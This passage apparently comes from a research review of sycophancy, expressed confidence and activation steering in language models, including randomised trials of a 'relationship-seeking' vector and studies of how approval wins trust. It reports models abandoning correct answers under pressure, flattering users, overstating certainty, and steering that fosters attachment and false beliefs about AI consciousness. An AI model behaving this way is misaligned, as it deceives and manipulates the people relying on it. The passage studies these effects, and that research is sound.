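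The researchers measured how often each copy dropped a correct answer when challenged, sided with the user's stated opinion, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The scores are percentages:

| Behaviour | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
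| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On average, the fine-tuned models were already about as sycophantic as the final ones. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in how often OLMo sided with the user's opinion, and it came from the reinforcement learning after preference training. The base models' high scores for dropping correct answers are harder to interpret, because a base model may change its answer because its output is unstable rather than because it defers to the user.

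These scores show when the behaviour appears. To study the direction behind it, Yang and colleagues gave models a user's biography and a two-option question, then built a vector from the difference between answers that agree with the user and answers that disagree. Vectors from all three base models could shift answers towards agreement or disagreement, so a steerable direction already exists after pre-training. They built vectors only for the base and final models, so how the direction develops between those stages is unknown.

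They then tested the final models' vectors on 20 prompts that ask for approval of something dubious, such as teaching a class that blood is blue inside the body. A judge model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers added random vectors of the same size:

| Model | No vector | Sycophancy vector | Random vectors (average of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | 49.5 | 27.0 |
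| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | 34.5 | 23.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | 48.5 | 22.5 |

General disruption therefore can't explain the large increases in SmolLM3 and Tülu. The result for OLMo is only about twice its standard error. The researchers picked this layer because it had the largest effect on the same 20 prompts, so all the increases may be somewhat inflated.

Like the consciousness vector in the previous section, though, these vectors may just make a model more likely to say yes. In the two-option test, strong steering made models choose "Agree" even when "Disagree" matched the user's view. The 20 prompts are all requests for agreement, so a tendency to say yes would look like sycophancy in response to them.

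This matters for the paper's other argument, about training data. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples had similar average projections on the sycophancy direction, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy from fine-tuning. However, a typical example from one of the highest-scoring datasets is a question about how much Mr. Johnson will spend on taking his children to the swimming pool. This question isn't sycophantic, so the projection may partly reflect cheerful text about named people.

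The preference data may also contribute to sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers had higher average projections than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the fine-tuning answers came from commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the models through those answers. The paper makes a good case that these models were sycophantic before their own preference training, but a weaker case that human preferences didn't cause the sycophancy.

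Post-training can also reduce flattery. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lower activity than its base model on vectors such as "enthusiastic" and "playful", and higher activity on "reflective" and "gloomy". When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while Sonnet 4.5 said the praise wasn't accurate.

### When agreeing is reasonable

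Users sometimes know things that a model doesn't, so a model should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that agreeing with false claims is a failure of this generally useful process. On their account, the model treats the user's claim as evidence but gives it too much weight.

In one experiment, four commercial models received multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, along with a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

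If models agree in order to please the user, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and found little difference in how much they agreed. I don't think this is very strong evidence against this explanation, because a habit that training rewarded could persist even when the user can't see the answer.

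More worryingly, the study also found that models that rarely adopt a user's position tend to discount good evidence too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a trustworthy source took the same position, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. In half of these cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. A low sycophancy score can therefore be a sign that a model rarely changes its answer, even when it should.

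Shapira and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and learning from reliable sources. In each of two small open models, they found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. In a separate search for weights that support learning from reliable sources, about a third were the same ones. Repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism.

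This seems to conflict with the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that steering can change sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement alone. But their main tests used only questions that the model could already answer, so it had nothing to learn from the user, and the tests couldn't have detected a loss of openness to correction. They didn't filter the questions about popular misconceptions this way, and the separation between the two kinds of agreement was weaker on those questions.

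Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, had earlier proposed a way to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They ask a model for the probability of some outcome three times: given the evidence alone, given the evidence plus an unnamed person's opinion, and given the evidence plus the same opinion from the user. The part they attribute to sycophancy is

user effect = P(outcome, user's opinion) − P(outcome, other person's opinion)

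In an invented example, if an unnamed person's opinion raises the probability from 60% to 66% and the user's raises it to 75%, the user effect is 9 points. Atwell and colleagues report robust evidence of such shifts on tasks such as moral judgements and predicting how conversations end. Shapira and colleagues likewise found that an unsupported claim has more influence when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party. The two papers are therefore compatible, because models respond to claims from many sources and give the user's claims some extra weight.

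Some of that extra weight could still be justified. Users usually know more about their own symptoms or workplace than an unnamed stranger does, and a fixed comparison between the two would count the extra weight as sycophancy even when it is justified.

Atwell and colleagues also compare the model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated probabilities. Suppose those probabilities give an outcome a 40% chance and make the evidence three times as likely if the outcome is true as if it is false. The odds go from 2:3 to 2:1, so the model should answer about 67%. If it answers 55%, and the user's opinion then moves it to 65%, sycophancy has made the answer more accurate for a bad reason, which measuring accuracy alone would not reveal.

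### Sounding certain

Models can also express more certainty than they should. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared how hedged a model's answer sounds with how much its answers vary. To measure the variation, they asked a question several times, grouped answers with the same meaning and computed

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

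where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers of "Paris" give 0, and five of "Paris" and five of "Lyon" give log 2, or about 0.69. A model that varies this much should hedge, but the correlation between hedging and semantic entropy was only moderate. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.59 across three sets of trivia questions.

Comparing questions that got hedged answers with questions that got confident ones produced a hedging vector. Adding it made three small models' answers more hedged, and subtracting it made them more assertive. A vector built from one set of questions also worked on the other sets.

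Ji and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by using a vector to bring each answer's wording closer to the model's semantic uncertainty. Confident wrong answers from Llama fell from 32% to 22% of the total, while refusals rose from 19% to 28% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. So the vector made the model commit to an answer less often, but didn't make it more knowledgeable.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100. They trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. When someone adds a·v, the projection on another direction changes by

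a × (length of v) × (cosine similarity)

so a push of 10 along the confidence direction would move the accuracy projection by less than 0.4. Steering had a large effect on the confidence that the base models stated about maths problems:

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

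The same vectors also worked in the chat versions of these models, but the stated confidence of two of those was already about 88%, which left little room to raise it.

Steering couldn't have changed accuracy in this experiment, because the models rated their confidence without solving the problem, and the researchers measured accuracy in separate runs. When a model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, its answers became less accurate the more steering shifted the stated confidence. A small cosine similarity with an accuracy direction therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector changes only the tone, since the solution depends on much more than that one direction.

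*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes raising or lowering a model's confidence rating by adding a vector just after the model writes its answer. The edit can't change the answer's accuracy because the answer is already written. Someone who controls the model could therefore attach "95% confident" to any answer it gives.

This makes expressed certainty the clearest known case of a representation that could be used to win misplaced trust. Raising the confidence rating on an unchanged answer makes the response less honest. Other cases are harder to judge, because a "loving" vector can change the advice itself, and people often disagree about how far a model should defer to a user. Steering expressed certainty can also improve honesty. When Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, the average gap between Mistral's stated confidence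 and its actual accuracy fell from 35 points to 3.

Adding a confidence vector before a model answers could do a different kind of harm, by making the model guess when it would otherwise say "I don't know." *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) both steer confidence while a model decides whether to answer or abstain. Ji and colleagues made a model refuse more often by adjusting its hedging, which suggests that the opposite adjustment would make it guess more often.

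In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to wrong statements cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%. A vector that removed hedges from a model's wrong answers might therefore lead people to accept more of those answers, though the experiment changed the text, not the model's activations.

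## How do people respond to a steered model?

In most experiments so far, researchers have scored the steered text using answer keys or other models. The main exception is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In December 2025 they reported two randomised trials in which 3,532 people talked to a model, most of them to a version with edited activations. The trials test how editing activations changes the model's replies and how those replies affect people, but not whether ordinary text would change the activations in the same way.

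### A vector for relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues steered a trait called relationship-seeking. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen defines it as producing output that encourages users to treat the model as a social partner. In the trials it covered humour, simulated emotion, gradual self-disclosure, signs of caring about the user and claims of lived experience. The vector therefore changes what the model claims as well as its tone. For example, a model that reminisces about a holiday is making a false claim, because it has never been on one.

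The researchers didn't use a difference of averages. They trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold, with a method called Bidirectional Preference Optimization. For each reply r, let

gain(r) = log( P(r with d·v added) / P(r without it) )

where d is +1 or −1 at random. Training adjusts v to minimise the average of

−log σ( d·β·(gain(warm) − gain(cold)) )

where β is a constant (0.1) and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When d is +1, the average falls if adding v makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely. When d is −1, it falls if subtracting v does the opposite. A single vector thus learns to work in both directions.

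Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, which the researchers turned into about 16,000 pairs. The researchers included conversations in which the model's earlier replies were warm and others in which they were cold, so that the vector would work regardless of the earlier tone. After trying nine layers of Llama 3.1 70B, they chose layer 31, which gave the best balance between control over the trait and coherent text. The trials used strengths of −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (warmest).

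This vector was trained by gradient descent, as were Hewitt's counterexamples, in which one vector produced unrelated behaviours at different strengths. It was therefore worth checking that this vector had the same effect throughout the range. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength, and ratings of coherence showed no significant linear trend. A test for a linear trend would miss a drop in coherence at both ends of the range, but coherence ratings from a judge model also fell only slightly, by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

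### Checks on the vector

A participant who disliked a chatty model might tell it to be more formal, which would undo the experiment. To test for this, Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a change of style partway through a conversation, with requests such as "act more like a tool". At steering strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, these requests changed the model's relationship-seeking score by less than 0.25 points on the 10-point scale. When they used prompts instead of steering to make models warm, a request to tone down the warmth lowered the score by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The score of Llama without any steering changed by 4.2 points.

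So text in the prompt weakened this vector's effect far less than that of the extraversion vector, which a character description overrode. One reason may be that this vector's training data mixed warm and cold conversations. However, this test used a strength of 1.5, which is higher than any in the trials. At 0.5, where most of the effects on people peaked, a request for plainer replies may have had more influence.

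The vector also gave finer control than prompting over how relationship-seeking the model was. Each unit of strength raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, while an equivalent step in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The vector was applied to Llama and the prompts to other models, so some of this difference may be due to the models rather than the method.

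The researchers also ran 12 benchmarks to see whether steering damaged the model's abilities. Between −1 and 1, most scores were stable:

| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.4% | 94.2% |

Sycophancy was the exception, rising steadily with steering strength from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same side effect with their "loving" vector in Claude. This makes the trials harder to interpret, because a participant who felt closer to the warm model may have been responding to its friendliness or to how often it agreed with them. Adding a second vector to reduce sycophantic agreement might separate the two explanations, if it didn't also change the model's friendliness.

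### The two trials

Both trials recruited from the same pool of UK adults, which the researchers chose to match the census. In the four-week trial, 2,026 people had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. In the single-exposure trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered follow-up questions a month later. Nearly nine in ten participants completed each trial.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the five strengths, a type of topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates) and a model that either could or couldn't use their earlier chats. They didn't randomise participants between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within one.

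The main test subtracts the average result at the two negative strengths from the average at the two positive ones. Steering shifts the model's activations equally far in both groups, so general disruption is less likely to explain a difference. The table below gives the differences in the four-week trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The figures for interest in future companionship and for consciousness come from the end of the trial, and the others are averages over the month. Where the paper's main text has no interval, the table gives the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if steering had no effect.

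| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Engagingness | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpfulness | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
| Separation distress | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | p = 0.033 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 | p = 0.026 |
| Interest in future AI companionship | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
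| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 | p < 0.001 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.93 | p < 0.001 |

Separation distress here means how sad participants felt when conversations ended. Perceived understanding covers feeling connected to the AI and understood by it.

People liked the warm models more and felt better understood by them, but didn't find them any more helpful. The interval for helpfulness rules out a difference of more than about 2 points in either direction.

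### Why the strongest dose wasn't the most effective

The warmest model wasn't the most popular. Likeability, engagingness, the measures of attachment and interest in future companionship were all highest at a moderate strength, around 0.5, and lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

outcome = b₀ + b₁·a + b₂·a² + b₃·a³

where a is the steering strength. For these outcomes b₁ was positive, so some warmth helped, while b₂ and b₃ were negative, so the benefit ran out. Suppose, as an invented example, that b₁ = 8, b₂ = −3 and b₃ = −5. Compared with the unsteered model, likeability would change by:

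| Strength | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in likeability | −6.0 | −4.1 | 0 | +2.6 | 0 |

The main test would then give a difference of 6.4 points between warm and cold models. But the two warm models would beat the unsteered one by only 1.3 points on average, and most of the difference would come from people disliking the cold ones. The real differences are ambiguous in the same way, because they compare warm models with cold ones, and that is a bigger change than making an ordinary model warmer.

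Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at full strength to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel around robots that look almost human. Claims of lived experience or too much emotion may have made participants sceptical. If so, people may have some defence against a model that acts too friendly.

The defence doesn't seem to extend to the belief that AI really is conscious, which rose linearly with steering strength and showed no sign of falling at full strength. People may therefore have liked the warmest model less than the moderate one and still moved further towards believing that AI is conscious.

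### What changed over four weeks

The appeal of the warm models wore off. After the first session, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the 20th session, the advantage was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so over the 19 sessions after the first, the gap closed by

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points

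More than half of the change came from people coming to like the cold models more. A developer who trains a model on ratings from single conversations would overestimate how much people will prefer a warm style after a month.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by 1.92 points a week on average, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people "wanting" the model more while "liking" it less, a split that research on addiction also describes.

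Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, which weakens the evidence that they were growing steadily more attached. They may have been reacting to the end of the study instead. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

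To see whether individuals followed the same pattern, the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and distress rose or fell over the month. For 23.4% of participants, distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of dependency forming. They estimated one extra person with this pattern for every 20 who use a warm model instead of a cold one, or one for every 12 when the warm model also discusses emotional topics instead of politics. This method counts a tiny change the same as a large one. A separate analysis of the size of the changes gave a similar result, but it would also include the jump in the last week.

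The one behavioural measure was whether participants chose to say goodbye to the model at the end of the four weeks or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it, compared with 28% in the single-exposure trial. Within the four-week trial, goodbyes were most common at moderate strength. They were also common with the coldest model, so the overall difference between warm and cold models wasn't significant. The researchers suspect people said goodbye to the coldest model because they were curious how such a formal system would respond. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths.

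Gausen describes the trial as finding self-reinforcing loops of attachment. The evidence for a loop is that participants who felt sadder when conversations ended also wanted more AI companionship in future. Someone who already enjoys talking to chatbots would probably score high on both, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The randomised comparison supports the narrower claim that four weeks with a warm model left people more interested in AI companionship than four weeks with a cold one.

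Warm models improved people's mood during conversations by 2.89 points more than cold ones did (95% interval 1.67 to 4.12), though this benefit shrank over the month. Warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. The intervals exclude differences much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, so any average effect of a month of daily conversations with a warm model, good or bad, is small.

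One conversation had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship or their beliefs about AI consciousness. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such changes require repeated exposure. But people in this trial answered these questions a month after their only conversation, while those in the longer trial had been talking to the model until the end. A single conversation might have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it.

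### Reliance, advice and false impressions

The trials didn't test whether participants would accept wrong answers from the steered model, so they can't show directly that steering causes misplaced trust.

The closest measure is reliance, which combines participants' own reports of how much they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice and used information it had given them. The difference of 2.7 points is among the smallest in the table. The topic of conversation may affect reliance more than the model's warmth does. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics (95% interval 6.4 to 10.9), and that gap grew over the month.

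Still, the result comes close to the test from the first section, which varies warmth while holding accuracy fixed. The steered model's knowledge and reasoning scores barely changed, and participants didn't think it was more helpful, but they relied on it slightly more. Because sycophancy rose with warmth, the warm models were probably less honest as well. The extra reliance looks like unearned trust, but the result doesn't prove it, because exam scores don't measure the quality of the advice, which could have varied with steering strength.

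Participants in the trials thought that the warm models were more personalised to them than the cold ones, by 8.9 points, even when the model had no access to their earlier chats. That impression was clearly false and came from the model's manner. Someone who thinks an assistant remembers their circumstances might give its advice too much weight, although the researchers didn't report on that link.

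The change in beliefs about consciousness is harder to classify. Most participants still believed that AI isn't conscious, and philosophers disagree about what would settle the question. But the vector made the model more likely to simulate emotion and claim experiences, which is poor evidence of consciousness when someone has edited the activations to produce that behavior. A cold version of the same model would give people a different view of what AI is like, even though no difference in the underlying system could justify it.

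The trials also tested persuasion. Each week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the model, and they also talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues registered their analysis of these tasks in advance and are reporting the results in a separate paper. Gausen suggests a system could use its rapport with someone to persuade them more effectively. The donation task could test this, because it measures what people do with their own money after weeks of contact.

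### Who responds most

Some groups scored higher on several outcomes. Heavy AI users scored 11.2 points higher on reliance and 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI. Religious participants scored 6.8 points higher on reliance than secular ones, and members of ethnic minorities scored 6.6 points higher than White participants. People with poorer social health at the start found the models less engaging but were more interested in future AI companionship.

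Kirk and colleagues describe this as greater susceptibility, which could be misleading because these groups reported more reliance across the whole trial, including with cold models. Heavy users may have relied on AI more from the start. The researchers also tested whether any group responded differently to the combination of a warm model and emotional topics, and none of the 104 tests remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The trial offers little evidence that warmth works especially well on lonely people, though it may have been too small to detect such differences.

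### How warm are released models?

To relate the trial to ordinary products, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking, and the average score rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20) on a scale of about 10 points. The researchers also scored their steered Llama at the five steering strengths, which let them convert any model's score into an equivalent strength. The median 2025 model corresponds to a strength of 0.27 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.39).

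Kirk and colleagues observe that this is close to the strength with the greatest effect on people, but it is about as close to zero. The position of the peak is also uncertain because the trial tested only five strengths. The comparison supports the simpler conclusion that a typical 2025 model was already somewhat warmer than unsteered Llama 3.1 70B and that developers were moving toward the peak.

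Two models with the same score may also affect users differently. For example, people could respond differently to a humorous model than to one that claims to have had a difficult childhood. So a product with a score equivalent to 0.27 may not affect users as Llama would at that strength.

### What readers notice in emotional text

The relationship-seeking trials measured people's reactions to conversations. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) instead tested which emotions 190 native English speakers could identify in each reply. The researchers built vectors for six emotions from differences between the model's average activations on labelled Reddit comments, and added them at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B. Each participant read replies to one of 19 prompts, such as "Compare the quality of coffee and tea",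 at eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35, and rated the intensity of all six emotions and the text's comprehensibility on scales from 0 to 7.

Stronger steering made five of the emotions more noticeable. The results for three of them show the cost:

| Emotion | Measure | No steering | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Intensity | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
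| | Comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 2.77 |
| Fear | Intensity | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Anger | Intensity | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.16 | 4.10 |

Ratings for sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.54 at full steering strength. Ratings for joy started higher, at 2.57, and peaked at 4.63 before falling to 3.83. Steering towards either emotion made the texts only slightly less comprehensible. The vector for surprise didn't work, and ratings for surprise fell slightly.

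Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of around 0.15, beyond which the text starts to get harder to follow. The emotions are still faint at that strength, with anger rising by only 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. For disgust, a strength of 0.25 more than doubles the intensity at 0.15 and lowers comprehensibility by about one point, so someone who wants a strong emotional effect may accept slightly worse text.

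Readers also noticed emotions that the researchers hadn't targeted. Text steered towards anger seemed more disgusted and sadder, and text steered towards fear seemed sadder. An automatic emotion classifier mostly missed this overlap. It also gave text steered towards anger an anger score of only about 0.2 out of 1, although people clearly perceived more anger, and it gave the same text a higher score for disgust. Averaged over the six emotions, the classifier's scores correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings as the steering strength changed. Researchers relying on the classifier alone would have found the general trend but might have concluded that the anger vector didn't work.

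Individual readers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of one person's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions for which steering worked, while the average of ten people's ratings reached 0.71 to 0.87. The researchers had also screened out people who were poor at recognising emotions in text. An ordinary user reading one reply might well miss a shift that is obvious in the averaged ratings.

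The same problem appears with a much smaller edit. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) changes a single neuron, one of the numbers computed inside a layer, to make replies more socially distant. In a blind comparison with control replies, people tended to find the steered replies more distant when they noticed a difference, but many pairs seemed about the same to them.

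The raters in the emotion study judged which emotion a text conveyed, not what they felt or whether they trusted it. One of Diallo and colleagues' examples suggests that steering a model's style can also change the facts it presents, although they describe style as a filter that leaves the facts alone. Asked to describe a typical family day in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon for breakfast and board games after dinner. With the anger vector at 0.2, it wrote that the children wore the same clothes every day because their parents couldn't afford new ones, and that the mother did the laundry by hand because she had no washing machine. A reader who noticed only the angrier tone would still have come away with a different picture of how families lived.

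## What leads people to trust a wrong answer?

Most experiments on misplaced trust use a system prompt to tell a chatbot how to behave, or show people replies that a model wrote earlier. All the studies in this section use one of these methods and don't change the model's activations, so they test only how a reply affects the person reading it. They are still relevant to steering because a user sees only the text, and the same flattering sentence should have the same effect whether a steering vector or a prompt produced it. However, steering vectors can make text less coherent, so a steered model might win less trust than the models in these studies did.

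### How to measure misplaced trust

Suppose a chatbot gets half of 100 questions right, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. They accept 75 answers in total, 35 of which are wrong. Their judgement barely helps them, since only about 53% of the answers they accept are right, compared with 50% if they had accepted every answer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition that catches this problem: appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A simple measure is

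discrimination = % of right answers accepted − % of wrong answers accepted

which is 10 points in the example. A change of style can affect this number, or it can make people more willing to accept everything. With the same chatbot, the two effects might look like this:

| Style | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
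| Plain | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 67% |
| Makes people accept more of everything | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 64% |
| Makes errors harder to spot | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 53% |

The second style doesn't change how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it leads them to accept more wrong answers. Whether that is bad depends on how often the chatbot is right. If it were right 95% of the time, the same change would lead people to accept 9.5 more right answers per 100 questions and only 0.5 more wrong ones. A study therefore needs to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, along with the accuracy of the advice.

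Many studies don't measure whether people accept wrong answers. Some ask whether people liked the chatbot, such as whether they found it respectful or satisfying to talk to. Others measure stated trust, meaning how reliable or honest people say it is. Even a study of acceptance may not involve a correct answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) counts how many people reject a budget after an assistant argues that it is too high, taking their earlier decision into account. This measures the assistant's influence but can't show whether anyone should have resisted it.

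### Approval wins trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The table shows the difference between the approving and disapproving versions, on seven-point scales for the first three outcomes and scales from 0 to 7 for trust, with 95% intervals:

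| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Intention to return | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
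| Trust in competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

In the first and third experiments, these effects amount to 6% to 8% more trust in competence, 6% to 9% more moral trust and a 13% stronger intention to return.

Neither chatbot in the live experiment had earned this trust, because each one's verdict was set before the user typed anything. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the system prompt told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. People trusted the approving chatbot more, so the verdict itself must have affected their trust.

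It is less clear that people would rate an approving reply above a fair-minded one. The experiments had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from people marking down a chatbot that condemned them. The live experiment also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who were told they were in the right may have been in the right.

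The moral trust scale is also closer to a measure of liking than the competence trust scale is. It averages ratings of whether the model is truthful, has integrity, is considerate and has goodwill, and a polite chatbot could score well on the last two while being wrong. The competence scale covers whether the model is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Ratings on that scale rose too, so people weren't just saying that the approving model was nicer.

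A friendlier tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. This suggests that approval changes these judgements more than a friendly style does, which is relevant to warmth vectors. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much as a reply they thought came from a person. Labelling replies as AI-written could therefore lower the trust people report without protecting them from the replies' influence.

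### Accuracy can cost a model approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. All four first answered factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pressed for another answer. After this pressure, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. On a separate exam without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the instructions had changed how easily pressure changed the model's answers without affecting its knowledge.

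Then 200 people each discussed three topics with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the others for respect and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. They also rated it 0.5 points lower for trust than the ordinary version. The strongly sycophantic version's ratings were no different from the ordinary version's, even though it had given up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure.

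The accuracy scores and the ratings come from different tasks, and the discussion topics have no correct answer, so participants weren't choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The study does show that a model can be much better at sticking to correct answers and still get worse reviews. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people objected to the disagreement or to how the model expressed it, since their prompts changed both.

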